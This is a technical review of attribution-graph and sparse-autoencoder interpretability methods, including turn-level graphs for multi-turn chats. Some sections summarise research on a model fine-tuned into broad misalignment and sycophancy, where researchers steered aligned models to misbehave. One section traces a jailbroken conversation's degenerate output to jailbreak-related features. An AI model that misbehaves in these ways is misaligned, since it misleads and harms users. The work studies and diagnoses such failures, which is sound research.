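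### The case studies were a coarser check

The most persuasive evidence in the original work is probably its case studies, in which the researchers changed parts of a circuit and watched the answer change. Claude 3.5 Haiku, given 36 + 59, has features for the last digits 6 and 9, the rough size of the numbers, and particular sums. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. That fits the graph, since the part that handles rough size still works and 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

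The researchers call the validation these experiments provide "very coarse". They usually perturbed several related features together, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and tried several layers before reporting the one with the largest effect. A graph predicts the size of every feature's effect from every layer, so checking only the direction of a group's effect at the layer where that effect is largest leaves nearly all of those predictions untested.

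They also often needed unnaturally large changes, because setting features to zero frequently didn't alter the answer. Instead, they set features to negative multiples of their normal values. In the earlier acronym example, setting a feature that promotes an "A" in the second position to minus its normal value had only a minor effect, but setting it to minus five times that value had a visible one. A change this large is far too big to expect a first-order estimate to hold.

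### What fixed attention leaves out

All of these tests held attention fixed, so none of them could detect an error in how the graph treats attention. In some prompts, that treatment leaves out the main part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the earlier name to the output "Sally". The edge is correct, but it shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", not why it attended there.

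The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the model's answer, "B", to a feature on the letter B in the question, but doesn't show why the model chose B over A or C. An intervention that confirmed this edge wouldn't explain the choice either.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to fill this gap. An attention head decides where to look by computing a score for each pair of tokens. The token that is gathering information is the query, and the token it might look at is the key. In a standard attention layer, the score is a product of the two residual streams, $x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k$. Since SAE features add up to most of each stream, the score splits into contributions from pairs of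 features:

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so a reader can trace an edge to the heads that carry it, and then to the feature pairs that made those heads attend where they did.

In the Sally example, the heads behind the edge respond to features for the name of an aunt or uncle, among others. Kamath and colleagues weakened these features at the first "Sally", but only in the part of the computation that sets attention scores, and only in the 3 to 10 per cent of heads that contributed most. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. They suspect they needed so many heads because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze attention in the remaining heads, fewer than half as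 many were enough. This suggests that experiments with frozen attention can make a mechanism look more concentrated than it is.

For the multiple-choice question, the important heads respond to features that mark a correct answer. When the researchers weakened these features on option B and added them to A or C, the model's choice shifted as expected. But they couldn't trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

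Separating the heads can also explain differences that an ordinary graph can't. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. In both cases, the relevant later features receive strong input from broadly similar features on the word "banana", but one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour matches and another set when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No".

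However, the extension explains attention scores, not the final share of attention each token receives, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose a feature pair adds 2 to the score of a token. If that token scores 5 and the only other token scores 0, removing the pair lowers its share of attention from 99 to 95 per cent. If the other token scores 4, the same removal lowers the share from 73 to 27 per cent. The extension is also less exact. To identify which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues connect SAE features only between neighbouring layers. Those edges pass through the real MLPs, so they are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt being studied. The evidence for the method so far consists of case studies like these, which are convincing individually but don't give a success rate.

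### Does attribution beat a cheaper guess?

An attribution is only worth computing if it predicts interventions better than something simpler, such as how active each feature is. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on their 20 prompts by measuring how much removing each feature changed the model's distribution over next tokens. The graph's influence scores predicted the change best, followed by the direct edges to the output and then the feature's activation.

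OpenAI researchers found a similar advantage on a more practical problem. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved in many other ways as well. They wanted to find the responsible features among the roughly two million in their SAE. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, and scored each feature $i$ at each token $t$ by

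$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the model's activation vector, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. The score estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature's direction were set to its average. They averaged over tokens and took the difference between the bad answers and the good ones.

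They then steered models with each of the 100 top-scoring features, adding or subtracting its direction while the model wrote new answers, and had GPT-5 grade the results. They did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from misbehaviour, and their average effect was larger. They found the same pattern using 148 pairs of answers for a second model, which validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, steering with the top-scoring feature made an aligned model misbehave more than steering with any other feature tested.

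This supports using attribution to shortlist features, but it tests the scores themselves only loosely. The score approximates the effect on an existing answer of setting a direction to its average, while the experiment steered along that direction as the model generated new answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish features that could produce an answer, which a plain gradient finds, from features that did produce it, which attribution is meant to find. Steering seems to be a better test for the first kind. Their comparison can't show how accurately the scores rank features within the top 100, or which effective features both lists missed.

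The advantage was smaller in a text-to-image model. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], which tends to draw a red stop sign when the prompt specifies a white one. The graph traces this to features on the words "stop sign" that promote red. The researchers suppressed the feature for red together with three others, and varied only how they chose those three. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced each image labelled the results for eight prompts, with 30 random starting points each.

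Features from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1 per cent of images. Features that tend to activate with the red feature gave it in 76.7 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed the object in fewer images, 13.8 per cent against 21.7 per cent. Co-activation was therefore nearly as good for finding features that produce the requested colour, and the graph mainly helped to avoid features that destroy the object.

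### Tests of whole circuits and groups

Testing features one at a time misses causes that can substitute for each other. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested entire circuits built from the model's own MLP neurons. Neurons need no trained dictionary, so they introduce no reconstruction error. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The parents are". The researchers ranked neurons by attribution on 300 training pairs and evaluated the top ones on 40 other pairs.

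If $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb form, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every component set to its mean, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

If the preference is 4 in the full model, 3.2 when only the circuit is kept and 0 when everything is replaced, the circuit is 80 per cent faithful. The researchers then replaced the circuit and kept the rest. If the preference remains, the model has another route to the answer outside the circuit.

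Arora and colleagues selected neurons with an attribution method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as linear when computing the gradient. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings, although it needs only one backward pass and their version of integrated gradients needed ten. They then tested edges separately, starting from the top 1,000 neurons. A circuit with about a tenth of the candidate edges was over 80 per cent faithful. Edge weights for direct influence did better than weights that included routes through intermediate neurons, which makes sense because the test cuts individual edges.

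Even so, high faithfulness doesn't require accurate weights. If two edges have true effects of 10 and 1, a method that scores them 6 and 5.5 will keep both, and the circuit will perform as well as it would with perfect scores. The test depends only on which edges rank above the cut-off, so it doesn't measure how much each edge contributes.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, asked whether groups of features do what their labels suggest. Their software groups the features in an attribution graph by how they respond to a few related prompts, so that one group might stand for Texas and another for saying "Austin". To test the groups in Gemma-2-2B, they suppressed the features for, say, Indiana and its capital, amplified those for Minnesota, and checked whether the model then named Minnesota's capital. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues,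 they let attention change in response, so no part of the result was guaranteed.

They repeated each swap with the same number of random features, spread over the layers in the same way. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer.

| What the model had to name | Pairs | Labelled groups | Matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
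| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The number of features the researchers changed cannot explain gaps this large. The success rates are best-case figures, though, because for each pair the researchers tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. They ran a similar search for the random features.

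Birardi and Paulo also swapped the features with the most influence in the graph, matched to the labelled groups in total influence. These swaps succeeded only 4.2 per cent of the time for capitals and 4.4 per cent for books, probably because many influential features are needed for every question of the same kind. For example, changing a feature that recognises that the answer is a capital doesn't favour one capital over another. An influence score can correctly measure a feature's importance but be useless for steering the model to a particular answer.

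In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, even though they almost never produced the intended one. Large changes to a model's activations easily disrupt an answer. If suppressing the features that supposedly caused an answer makes it less likely, that is weak evidence for the attribution unless matched random features have less effect.

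Some causal effects appear only when the experimenter changes two groups of features at once, so an edge tested by changing one group alone can wrongly seem to have no effect. In FLUX.1[schnell], Mazur and colleagues found a feature that suppresses cat features when the prompt mentions a dog. Inverting this feature alone produced no cats in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one. Doing both at lower strengths turned the dog into a cat in 36 per cent of images.

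### Why the scores can't be ranked

The faithfulness of 80 per cent measures how much of a behaviour a circuit preserves, the swap rate of 72.8 per cent measures how often an intervention can be made to work, and the correlation of 0.72 measures how well scores rank effects. These measures cannot be converted into one another, even though the numbers look similar.

The image experiments don't fit on the same scale either. Mazur and colleagues judged their interventions by what appeared in the finished picture, after the signal had passed through many layers that their graphs don't cover. They also report that, leaving out a constant, the features in a pruned graph accounted for 46 per cent of a target's pre-activation in the part of the model that processes the image and 84 per cent in the part that processes the prompt. These shares measure how complete a graph is, and a nearly complete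 graph could still predict interventions badly.

Even two correlations may not be comparable, because the choice of what to test can raise or lower them. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients on text tokens with the effects of ablation, and it reports a lower correlation when every token is included. The researchers suspect that most tokens have scores near zero, where the ranking is mostly noise. Testing only top-ranked edges avoids that noise, but it also narrows the range of weights, which lowers the correlation, as explained earlier. So a correlation over all the features in a graph can't serve as a benchmark for the one Der and colleagues measured over the 40 strongest edges.

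## How are attributions computed for a whole turn, and what do they show?

A graph of features at single tokens soon grows too large to read. Der and colleagues give the example of a conversation with ten turns and 250 tokens, studied with SAEs at four layers, each with 128 active features at a time. A graph with a node for each active feature at each token and layer has 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000 nodes. Using a node for each active feature in each turn, rather than at each token, reduces this to 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120.

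The number of edges falls much further. If an edge can run from any feature to any feature at a higher layer that comes no earlier in the conversation, the token-level graph has about 3.1 billion possible edges and the turn-level graph has about 5.4 million. The example understates the problem because its turns average only 25 tokens, while the average turn in Der and colleagues' training data had roughly 180. The reduction in nodes grows in proportion to turn length.

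In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short reports from Anthropic's interpretability team, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe a problem besides size, which is that many SAE features are "boring" because they respond to syntax or to the particular words a model uses to express a decision. Earlier work on persona vectors had found that a model's average activation over a response carries more abstract information, such as whether the model is flattering the user. Der and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over each turn and then trained an SAE on the averages.

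### Three kinds of SAE

Let $x_t$ be the activation at token $t$ and $\bar x$ the mean over all the tokens of a turn. Der and colleagues compare three SAEs, which differ mainly in what they have to reconstruct. With hats for the reconstructions, the main terms of their losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{per-token:}\quad & \|x_t-\hat x_t\|^2\\
\text{turn-averaged:}\quad & \|\bar x-\hat{\bar x}\|^2\\
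\text{nested:}\quad & \|x_t-\hat x_t\|^2+\lambda\,\|\bar x-\hat{\bar x}_{\text{inner}}\|^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

In the nested SAE, an inner group of 16,384 features is trained to reconstruct the turn's mean alone, and all 32,768 features together are trained to reconstruct each token. The two objectives have equal weight ($\lambda = 1$). Two SAEs trained separately, one on means and one on tokens, wouldn't work for an attribution graph that needs both kinds of feature. Each SAE would represent the steady part of the activations with its own features, so the graph would count that part's influence twice.

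Averaging over a turn works like a low-pass filter: it keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones. Suppose that in a turn of 50 tokens, one direction has a strength of 4 throughout because the whole turn is about cooking, and another has a strength of 20 only on the word "saffron". In the mean, the first still has a strength of 4, but the second shrinks to 0.4. An SAE trained on means would therefore gain little from a feature for "saffron".

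A turn-averaged feature is computed by averaging across tokens before applying the cut-off, so its value can differ from the average of a per-token feature's activations. For example, suppose a feature has pre-activations of 6, −2, −2 and −2 on four tokens, with a cut-off at zero. Encoding each token with the SAE and then averaging gives an activation of 6/4 = 1.5 for the turn. Averaging first gives a mean pre-activation of 0, so the feature is off.

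Der and colleagues use a puzzle to show how per-token and turn-averaged features differ in what they describe. Asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The most active per-token features concerned digits, arithmetic and number systems. The turn-averaged SAE had a feature for wrong answers to puzzles about excluding a digit.

For the graphs, they trained each kind of SAE at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which are roughly 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the way through the model. The training text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They trained on both speakers' turns because an SAE trained only on assistant turns reconstructed users' turns badly. At layer 21, its normalised squared error was 0.088 on assistant turns but 0.272 on users' turns. Training on both speakers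 left the error on assistant turns unchanged and cut the error on users' turns to 0.101. Errors were still highest at layer 6, at 0.204 and 0.167.

A small error on turn means doesn't imply a small error on tokens. The average squared size of a turn's activations splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_t\|x_t\|^2=\|\bar x\|^2+\frac1n\sum_t\|x_t-\bar x\|^2 .$$

If the second part makes up 40 per cent of the total, an SAE that reconstructs every mean perfectly still leaves 40 per cent of the token activations unexplained. The per-token and nested SAEs do have comparable errors on tokens, 0.162 and 0.167. So the nested SAE loses very little accuracy on tokens by including turn-level features, and its graphs later scored best on measures of how much of the computation the features cover.

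*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) trains some of an SAE's features to be similarly active on neighbouring tokens. The SAE still encodes each token separately, so a graph built from it would need pooling to make it smaller.

### The weight of an edge between two turns

Der and colleagues build their graphs with circuit-tracer, a software framework based on Ameisen and colleagues' method. The weight of an edge from feature A in the source turn $T_A$ to feature B in the target turn $T_B$ is

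$$W_{A\to B}=\frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t\in T_A}a_{A,t}\,(\hat d_A\cdot g_t),\qquad g_t=\frac{1}{|T_B|}\sum_{s\in T_B}\left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_t}\right)^{\!\top}\hat d_B .$$

In the formula, $h_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$ of the source turn, at A's layer, and $h_s$ is the stream at token $s$ of the target turn, at B's layer. The matrix $\partial h_s/\partial h_t$ describes how a small change in $h_t$ alters $h_s$. Multiplying it by B's direction $\hat d_B$ keeps only the part of the change that affects B. Summing over $s$ and dividing by the number of tokens $|T_B|$ gives the effect on B's average pre-activation over the target turn.

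The product $\hat d_A \cdot g_t$ is then the slope at source token $t$, or how much B's average rises per unit of A's direction added there. Multiplying this slope by A's activation $a_{A,t}$ gives activation times gradient, and summing over $t$ and dividing by $|T_A|$ averages this product over the source turn.

Only the activation term differs between the three kinds of SAE. A turn-averaged feature has one activation for the whole turn, computed from the mean, so $a_{A,t}$ is the same at every token. For per-token and nested features, $a_{A,t}$ is the activation at token $t$. Averaging the edges for these features over a turn gives what may be called pooled per-token attribution. A pooled edge connects two turns, unlike an edge between two single tokens.

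For example, a source turn of three tokens might have slopes of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. Each slope is already an average over the tokens of the target turn. If the target turn has two tokens, the 0.4 could be the average of a slope of 0.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

| Activation of A at the three tokens | Activation × slope | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 (constant) | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.2 / 3 = 0.4 |
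| 0, 6, 0 (active at the second token) | 0, 2.4, 0 | 2.4 / 3 = 0.8 |
| 6, 0, 0 (active at the first token) | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 |

The average activation is 2 in every row, but the weight varies fourfold. If $s_t$ stands for the slope at token $t$, the average of the products is

$$\frac1n\sum_t a_t s_t=\bar a\,\bar s+\mathrm{cov}(a,s).$$

The covariance is positive when A is active at the tokens that B depends on most, and negative when it is active elsewhere. Averaging A's activation over the turn makes it constant, so the covariance is zero and the edge doesn't reflect whether A is active at the tokens B depends on most. Averaging can also assign a feature to tokens that come before any sign of it. If a user's message opens with small talk and ends with an insult, a turn-averaged feature for hostility has the same activation on the first "hello" as on the last word.

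### What the division by turn length does

Der and colleagues divide by the lengths of both turns because they want weights that don't depend on length. Dividing by $|T_B|$ makes the target an average over B's turn. Dividing by $|T_A|$ makes the weight an average effect per token of A's turn. In the first row of the table, the first-order estimate is that removing A from all three tokens would lower B's average pre-activation by 1.2, and the edge weight is a third of that. Estimating how much B depends on A's presence in the whole turn therefore requires multiplying the weight by the number of tokens in A's turn.

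This hardly affects comparisons between features within one turn, which all have the same divisor, but it can greatly affect comparisons between turns. Suppose an earlier turn influences B only through attention, and B's turn gives 20 per cent of its attention to that earlier turn, spread evenly over its tokens. If the earlier turn has 10 tokens, each gets 2 per cent, and if it has 100, each gets 0.2 per cent. The slopes shrink in proportion, so removing a feature of the same strength from the whole turn would have the same effect in both cases. But the weight is ten times smaller for the longer turn, because the slopes already shrink with length and the formula divides by length again.

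The weights are equal only if the slope at each token is the same in a long turn as in a short one. In that case, removing the feature from the longer turn has ten times the effect. Real conversations probably contain both patterns and mixtures of them, so a long turn with low weights may still strongly influence the answer.

These edges cross MLPs, unlike Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder edges. The SAEs are at least five layers apart, and the derivative, as written, runs through everything between them, so the edge weights are approximations. An edge from layer 6 to layer 21 may also include influence that passes through features at layers 11 and 16 and is already counted in separate edges.

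A smaller uncertainty is that the formula uses B's decoder direction, the one B writes, as $\hat d_B$. An SAE computes a feature's pre-activation with its encoder, so if the encoder and decoder directions differ much, the weight estimates something slightly different from B's pre-activation.

Even a perfect estimate of the change in pre-activation wouldn't show which features switch on or off. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, setting one feature to zero changed which features were selected one layer later in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, across five pairs of public SAEs for small models.

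### Which paragraph of a system prompt mattered?

Der and colleagues first applied the method to a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. They had Claude write a prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with its own instruction, and eight questions, each meant to make one paragraph relevant. For example, one paragraph told the model to decline requests for recipes and steer the conversation to marine biology, and the matching question asked for a carbonara recipe. They treated each paragraph as a separate turn, which, with the question and the answer, made 14 turns and at most 14 × 4 × 128 = 7,168 feature nodes.

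For each question they worked out what share of the system prompt's total attribution came from the target paragraph:

$$\text{share}_k=\frac{\sum_{e\in F_k}W_e}{\sum_{e\in F_{\text{sys}}}W_e},$$

where $F_k$ is the set of edges that start from features in paragraph $k$ and $F_{\text{sys}}$ the set that start anywhere in the system prompt. They then subtracted the share of the same paragraph under a neutral request, which asked the model to write a few sentences expressing what it wanted to say to the reader. The table gives the neutral share for turn-averaged features and the rise for each kind of SAE, in percentage points. It counts paragraphs from 1, as the appendix of the paper does. The paper's own results table counts from 0, so its paragraph 3 is the fourth.

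| Target paragraph | Neutral share | Rise, turn-averaged | Rise, pooled per-token | Rise, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name and creator | 20.2% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2. Marine biology | 13.8% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4. Cooking | 9.1% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5. Politics | 8.5% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6. Crisis hotline | 6.2% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 8. Knowledge cut-off | 5.1% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10. Poetry | 4.4% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
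| 12. Mathematics | 6.2% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The target paragraph's share rose in all eight cases for all three kinds of SAE. If rises and falls were equally likely, all eight would rise once in 256 times, so the weights almost certainly carry some information about which instruction is relevant. But the rises are tiny, ranging from 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. The average rise is 0.74 points for turn-averaged features, 0.79 for pooled per-token features and 0.80 for nested ones, so the study gives no reason to prefer one kind of SAE.

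The raw shares alone would probably mislead a user. With the carbonara question, the cooking paragraph's share was 9.6 per cent. The paragraph with the assistant's name and creator, which has nothing to do with pasta, already had 20.2 per cent under the neutral request. The shares mostly fall from the beginning of the prompt to the end, possibly because features in an early paragraph can influence all the later ones. Early paragraphs therefore have more edges to other paragraphs, which would raise their shares if those edges are counted.

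The result may be small partly for legitimate reasons. The prompt also told the model to write formally and cite sources, instructions that apply to nearly every answer. Summing over thousands of edges also dilutes a strong effect that runs through only a few of them, and positive and negative weights can cancel.

The comparison uses only one neutral request, so a reader can't tell how much a paragraph's share moves between questions unrelated to it. If it normally moves by half a point, most of the rises in the table are unremarkable. More neutral requests would have fixed this. The eight questions could also have served as controls for each other, since the carbonara question, for example, is irrelevant to the paragraph on politics. The table covers only the target paragraphs, so another paragraph may have risen more. The study also compares the weights with what the prompt's author intended,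 rather than deleting the cooking paragraph and checking whether the model then supplies the recipe.

### A conversation that broke down

The second case study better illustrates how turn-level graphs might be used. Der and colleagues took a 14-turn conversation from the part of LMSYS-Chat-1M held out of training. The model first refuses a request, then complies, and finally produces repetitive, broken text. They wanted to trace the broken text back to its causes.

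Before pruning, the full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Edges between features run from a lower layer to a higher one, and from a turn to itself or a later turn. Fourteen turns give 105 such pairs of turns, and four layers give six pairs of layers. With 128 features on each side, there are 105 × 6 × 128² ≈ 10.3 million possible edges between features. The graph therefore connected nearly every pair of features it could, so the presence of an edge did not distinguish one pair from another.

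The researchers first pruned the graph automatically, keeping the nodes that accounted for 80 per cent of the total influence on the output and the edges that accounted for 98 per cent of the edge influence. This left about 1,300 nodes (18 per cent) and 110,000 edges (1 per cent). That was still far too much to read, so they built a small subgraph by hand, following the strongest edges back from the broken output and merging features with similar meanings.

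With turn-averaged features, the attributions can be read as explaining that the broken output was related to the adversarial pressure in the conversation. At layer 21, a feature for repetitive or degenerate text receives strong input from a layer-16 feature for jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). The jailbreak feature traces back to features in earlier turns for nuclear weapons, domination and AI models' standard safety disclaimers.

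The researchers found no such explanation using pooled per-token features. They found no feature specific to adversarial prompts. When they traced back from the repetition feature, they reached features for the names of chemical compounds and for JSON, a data format, neither of which seems to explain why the model began repeating itself.

The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on one conversation and on choices the researchers made by hand. Someone looking for a coherent story among 110,000 edges has a good chance of finding one, and a readable chain may still be wrong. Chemical names may well occur in a conversation about weapons, and a formatting feature could conceivably be related to repetition. The researchers could have tested the two accounts by suppressing the jailbreak feature in the earlier turns, checking whether the output still broke down, and then doing the same with the JSON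 feature. Their intervention tests used other conversations and measured changes in features, not in the text.

Per-token SAEs may still be able to learn a jailbreak feature, even though none appeared in the 14-turn graph. In another experiment, Der and colleagues collected answers that the model had written under instructions to cause harm, and others written under instructions to protect people. They ranked the features of separate SAEs at layer 19 by how much more active they were on the harmful answers. The three highest-ranked per-token features all had descriptions about jailbroken AIs producing dangerous content, and another in the top ten concerned jailbreak personas in role-play prompts. The lack of a jailbreak feature in the 14-turn graph may therefore be specific to layer 16, to that training run or to the way pooling selected features for the turn.

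### How good are the descriptions?

Interpreting a chain of features depends on having informative descriptions of those features. Der and colleagues tested the descriptions on 2,000 held-out assistant turns, using the layer-19 SAEs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. For the per-token and nested SAEs, they had to reduce many token-level activations to one list of features per turn. They either summed each feature's activations over the turn, which favours persistent features, or took the maximum, which favours features that are very strong on one token.

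In the first test, the judge received the feature descriptions for one turn and had to pick that turn out of ten candidates. It chose correctly 95.0 per cent of the time with per-token features using the maximum, 87.0 per cent with per-token features using the sum, and 73.9 per cent with turn-averaged features, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Descriptions that mention particular words make a text easy to recognise, and averaging removes most of the features that have them.

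The second test asked how completely the features describe a turn. Claude first filled in a form for each turn, with 24 fields such as topic, tone, structure, certainty and intended audience. The judge then compared two lists of features and chose the one that described the turn more fully. The order from the matching test reversed. Turn-averaged features won 87.9 per cent of their comparisons on average, though this figure is slightly inflated because one of the four opponents, the nested SAE with the maximum, lost nearly all its comparisons. They won 79.7 per cent against per-token features with the maximum, which had done best at matching. The short account by Der and colleagues gives 77 per cent for what seems to be the same comparison.

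Which kind of feature is more useful depends on the purpose. A researcher would want features that refer to particular words when looking for the exact phrase that set off a refusal, but turn-averaged features are probably more useful for describing how an assistant's manner changed over 14 turns.

The size of the advantage in coverage depends heavily on the judge. Researchers sometimes write the beginning of a judge's reply to help keep its answers in a fixed format. When Der and colleagues did this with Sonnet, the average win rate of turn-averaged features fell from 83.1 to 49.1 per cent, which is no better than chance. Doing the same with Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the win rate from 62.7 to 82.7 per cent. They concluded that Sonnet is unreliable when someone starts its reply, so they let it write the whole reply itself. They may be right, but the win rate still varies by 20 points across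 the three settings they consider informative.

They also tried a measure without a judge. They used an embedding model to turn each field of the form and each feature description into a vector, then calculated how close the best-matching descriptions came to each field. Turn-averaged features came first again, with an average similarity of 0.663, and the nested SAE with summed activations was just behind at 0.658. Apart from the winner, the two methods agreed on little. The judge had ranked the nested SAE with summed activations second from last, with 31.5 per cent of comparisons won.

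Language models also wrote all of the feature descriptions. Their instructions differed between the SAEs because one set included activations for whole turns and the other included activations for single tokens. Some of the advantage in coverage could therefore come from how the features were described.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found independent evidence that averaging leads to more abstract features. They trained SAEs on ordinary documents with a different model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and averaged over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens instead of conversation turns. They drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE and counted those that responded to a stable concept rather than just to a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern. Such features made up 34.8 per cent of the sample from the SAE trained on averages, and 17.2 per cent of the sample from a per-token SAE with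 the same number of features and the same training text.

In a test similar to finding a feature for jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues looked for features that detect backtracking, where a passage abandons one plan for another. When they rewrote the passages to remove cue words such as "wait", the best feature of the averaged SAE still detected 66 per cent of them. The two kinds of per-token SAE, one of which was a Temporal SAE, each detected less than 5 per cent. This makes it more believable that an averaged feature can represent something like adversarial pressure, which rarely depends on any single word, but it isn't evidence that the weight of an edge from that feature is accurate.

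## Do turn-level weights match measured effects as well as token-level ones?

Der and colleagues' test of their graphs doesn't show whether turn-level weights match measured effects as well as edges between single tokens do, because it included no such edges. The turn-level weights nearly always predicted the direction of a measured effect and predicted the ranking of effects reasonably well, although turn-averaged features did worse than per-token and nested ones. These differences between the three kinds of SAE are hard to interpret, because the weights describe a different change to the model from the one the experiment made.

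### How the test worked

Der and colleagues took 300 held-out conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns, and built three graphs for each conversation, one per kind of SAE. They tested the 40 cross-layer edges with the highest weights in each graph, for a total of 36,000 interventions. To test an edge from feature A to feature B, they added a unit vector along A's decoder direction to the residual stream at every token of A's turn, then measured how much B's pre-activation changed.

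The test adds the vector at every token of the message, even for per-token and nested features, which may be active at only a few tokens. If the source is a feature for the word "design", for example, every token gets a "design" signal. The intervention then applies to the whole turn, as the edge does, but it puts the model in a state that ordinary text would rarely produce.

The intervention suits turn-averaged features better because adding the same vector to every token shifts the turn's mean by exactly that vector and leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. Der and colleagues use this fact to reject a design with one SAE for the mean and another for each token's difference from that mean. A uniform shift doesn't change the second SAE's input, so an attribution graph couldn't connect the two sets of features.

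Recording pre-activations avoids the jumps at the cut-off that *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* describes. A pre-activation is also a weighted sum of the model's activations plus a constant, so its average over a turn equals the pre-activation computed from the turn's mean activations. The same kind of outcome therefore works for both turn-averaged and per-token features.

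### What they found

With all three kinds of SAE, the weight and the effect had the same sign for about 100 per cent of edges on average, and for at least 95 per cent (38 of 40) in every graph. Per-token features had the highest Spearman correlation and nested features the highest Pearson correlation. Turn-averaged features had weaker correlations, but Der and colleagues describe the agreement as substantial for all three.

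"Per-token" here refers to pooled weights. An edge between two turns of 180 tokens each, roughly the average length in the training data, combines 180 × 180 = 32,400 pairs of tokens into one number. The weights of individual pairs could be badly wrong, with errors that cancel in the average. Der and colleagues didn't test individual pairs, which would mean adding the vector at one token of A's turn and recording B at one token of its own turn. Their result therefore compares three ways of computing turn-level weights. The correlation of 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues reported for single-token features can't serve as the missing token-level result, because the two tests aren't comparable.

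### Exact weights could fail this test

The formulas show how much the mismatch between weight and intervention, mentioned earlier, can matter. Let $a$ be the activation of a turn-averaged source feature, $n$ the number of tokens in its turn, and $S$ the sum of the slopes over those tokens:

$$S=\sum_{t\in T_A}\hat d_A\cdot g_t .$$

If the model were exactly linear, adding a unit vector at every source token would change B's average pre-activation by $S$. The edge weight is

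$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\in T_A}a\,(\hat d_A\cdot g_t)=\frac{a}{n}\,S .$$

The weight is therefore the measured effect multiplied by $a/n$. The measured effect is how strongly B responds to an increase in A. The weight estimates how much of B's value depends on A's current value, divided by the length of A's turn. Because $a$ and $n$ differ from edge to edge, the weights and measured effects can rank the edges differently even if the model is linear.

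| | Edge from a short turn | Edge from a long turn |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the source | 8 | 10 |
| Tokens in the source turn | 20 | 200 |
| Sum of slopes | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Edge weight | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Effect of adding a unit vector at every token | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| The same effect divided by turn length | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Drop in the target if the source is removed, divided by turn length | 0.04 | 0.02 |

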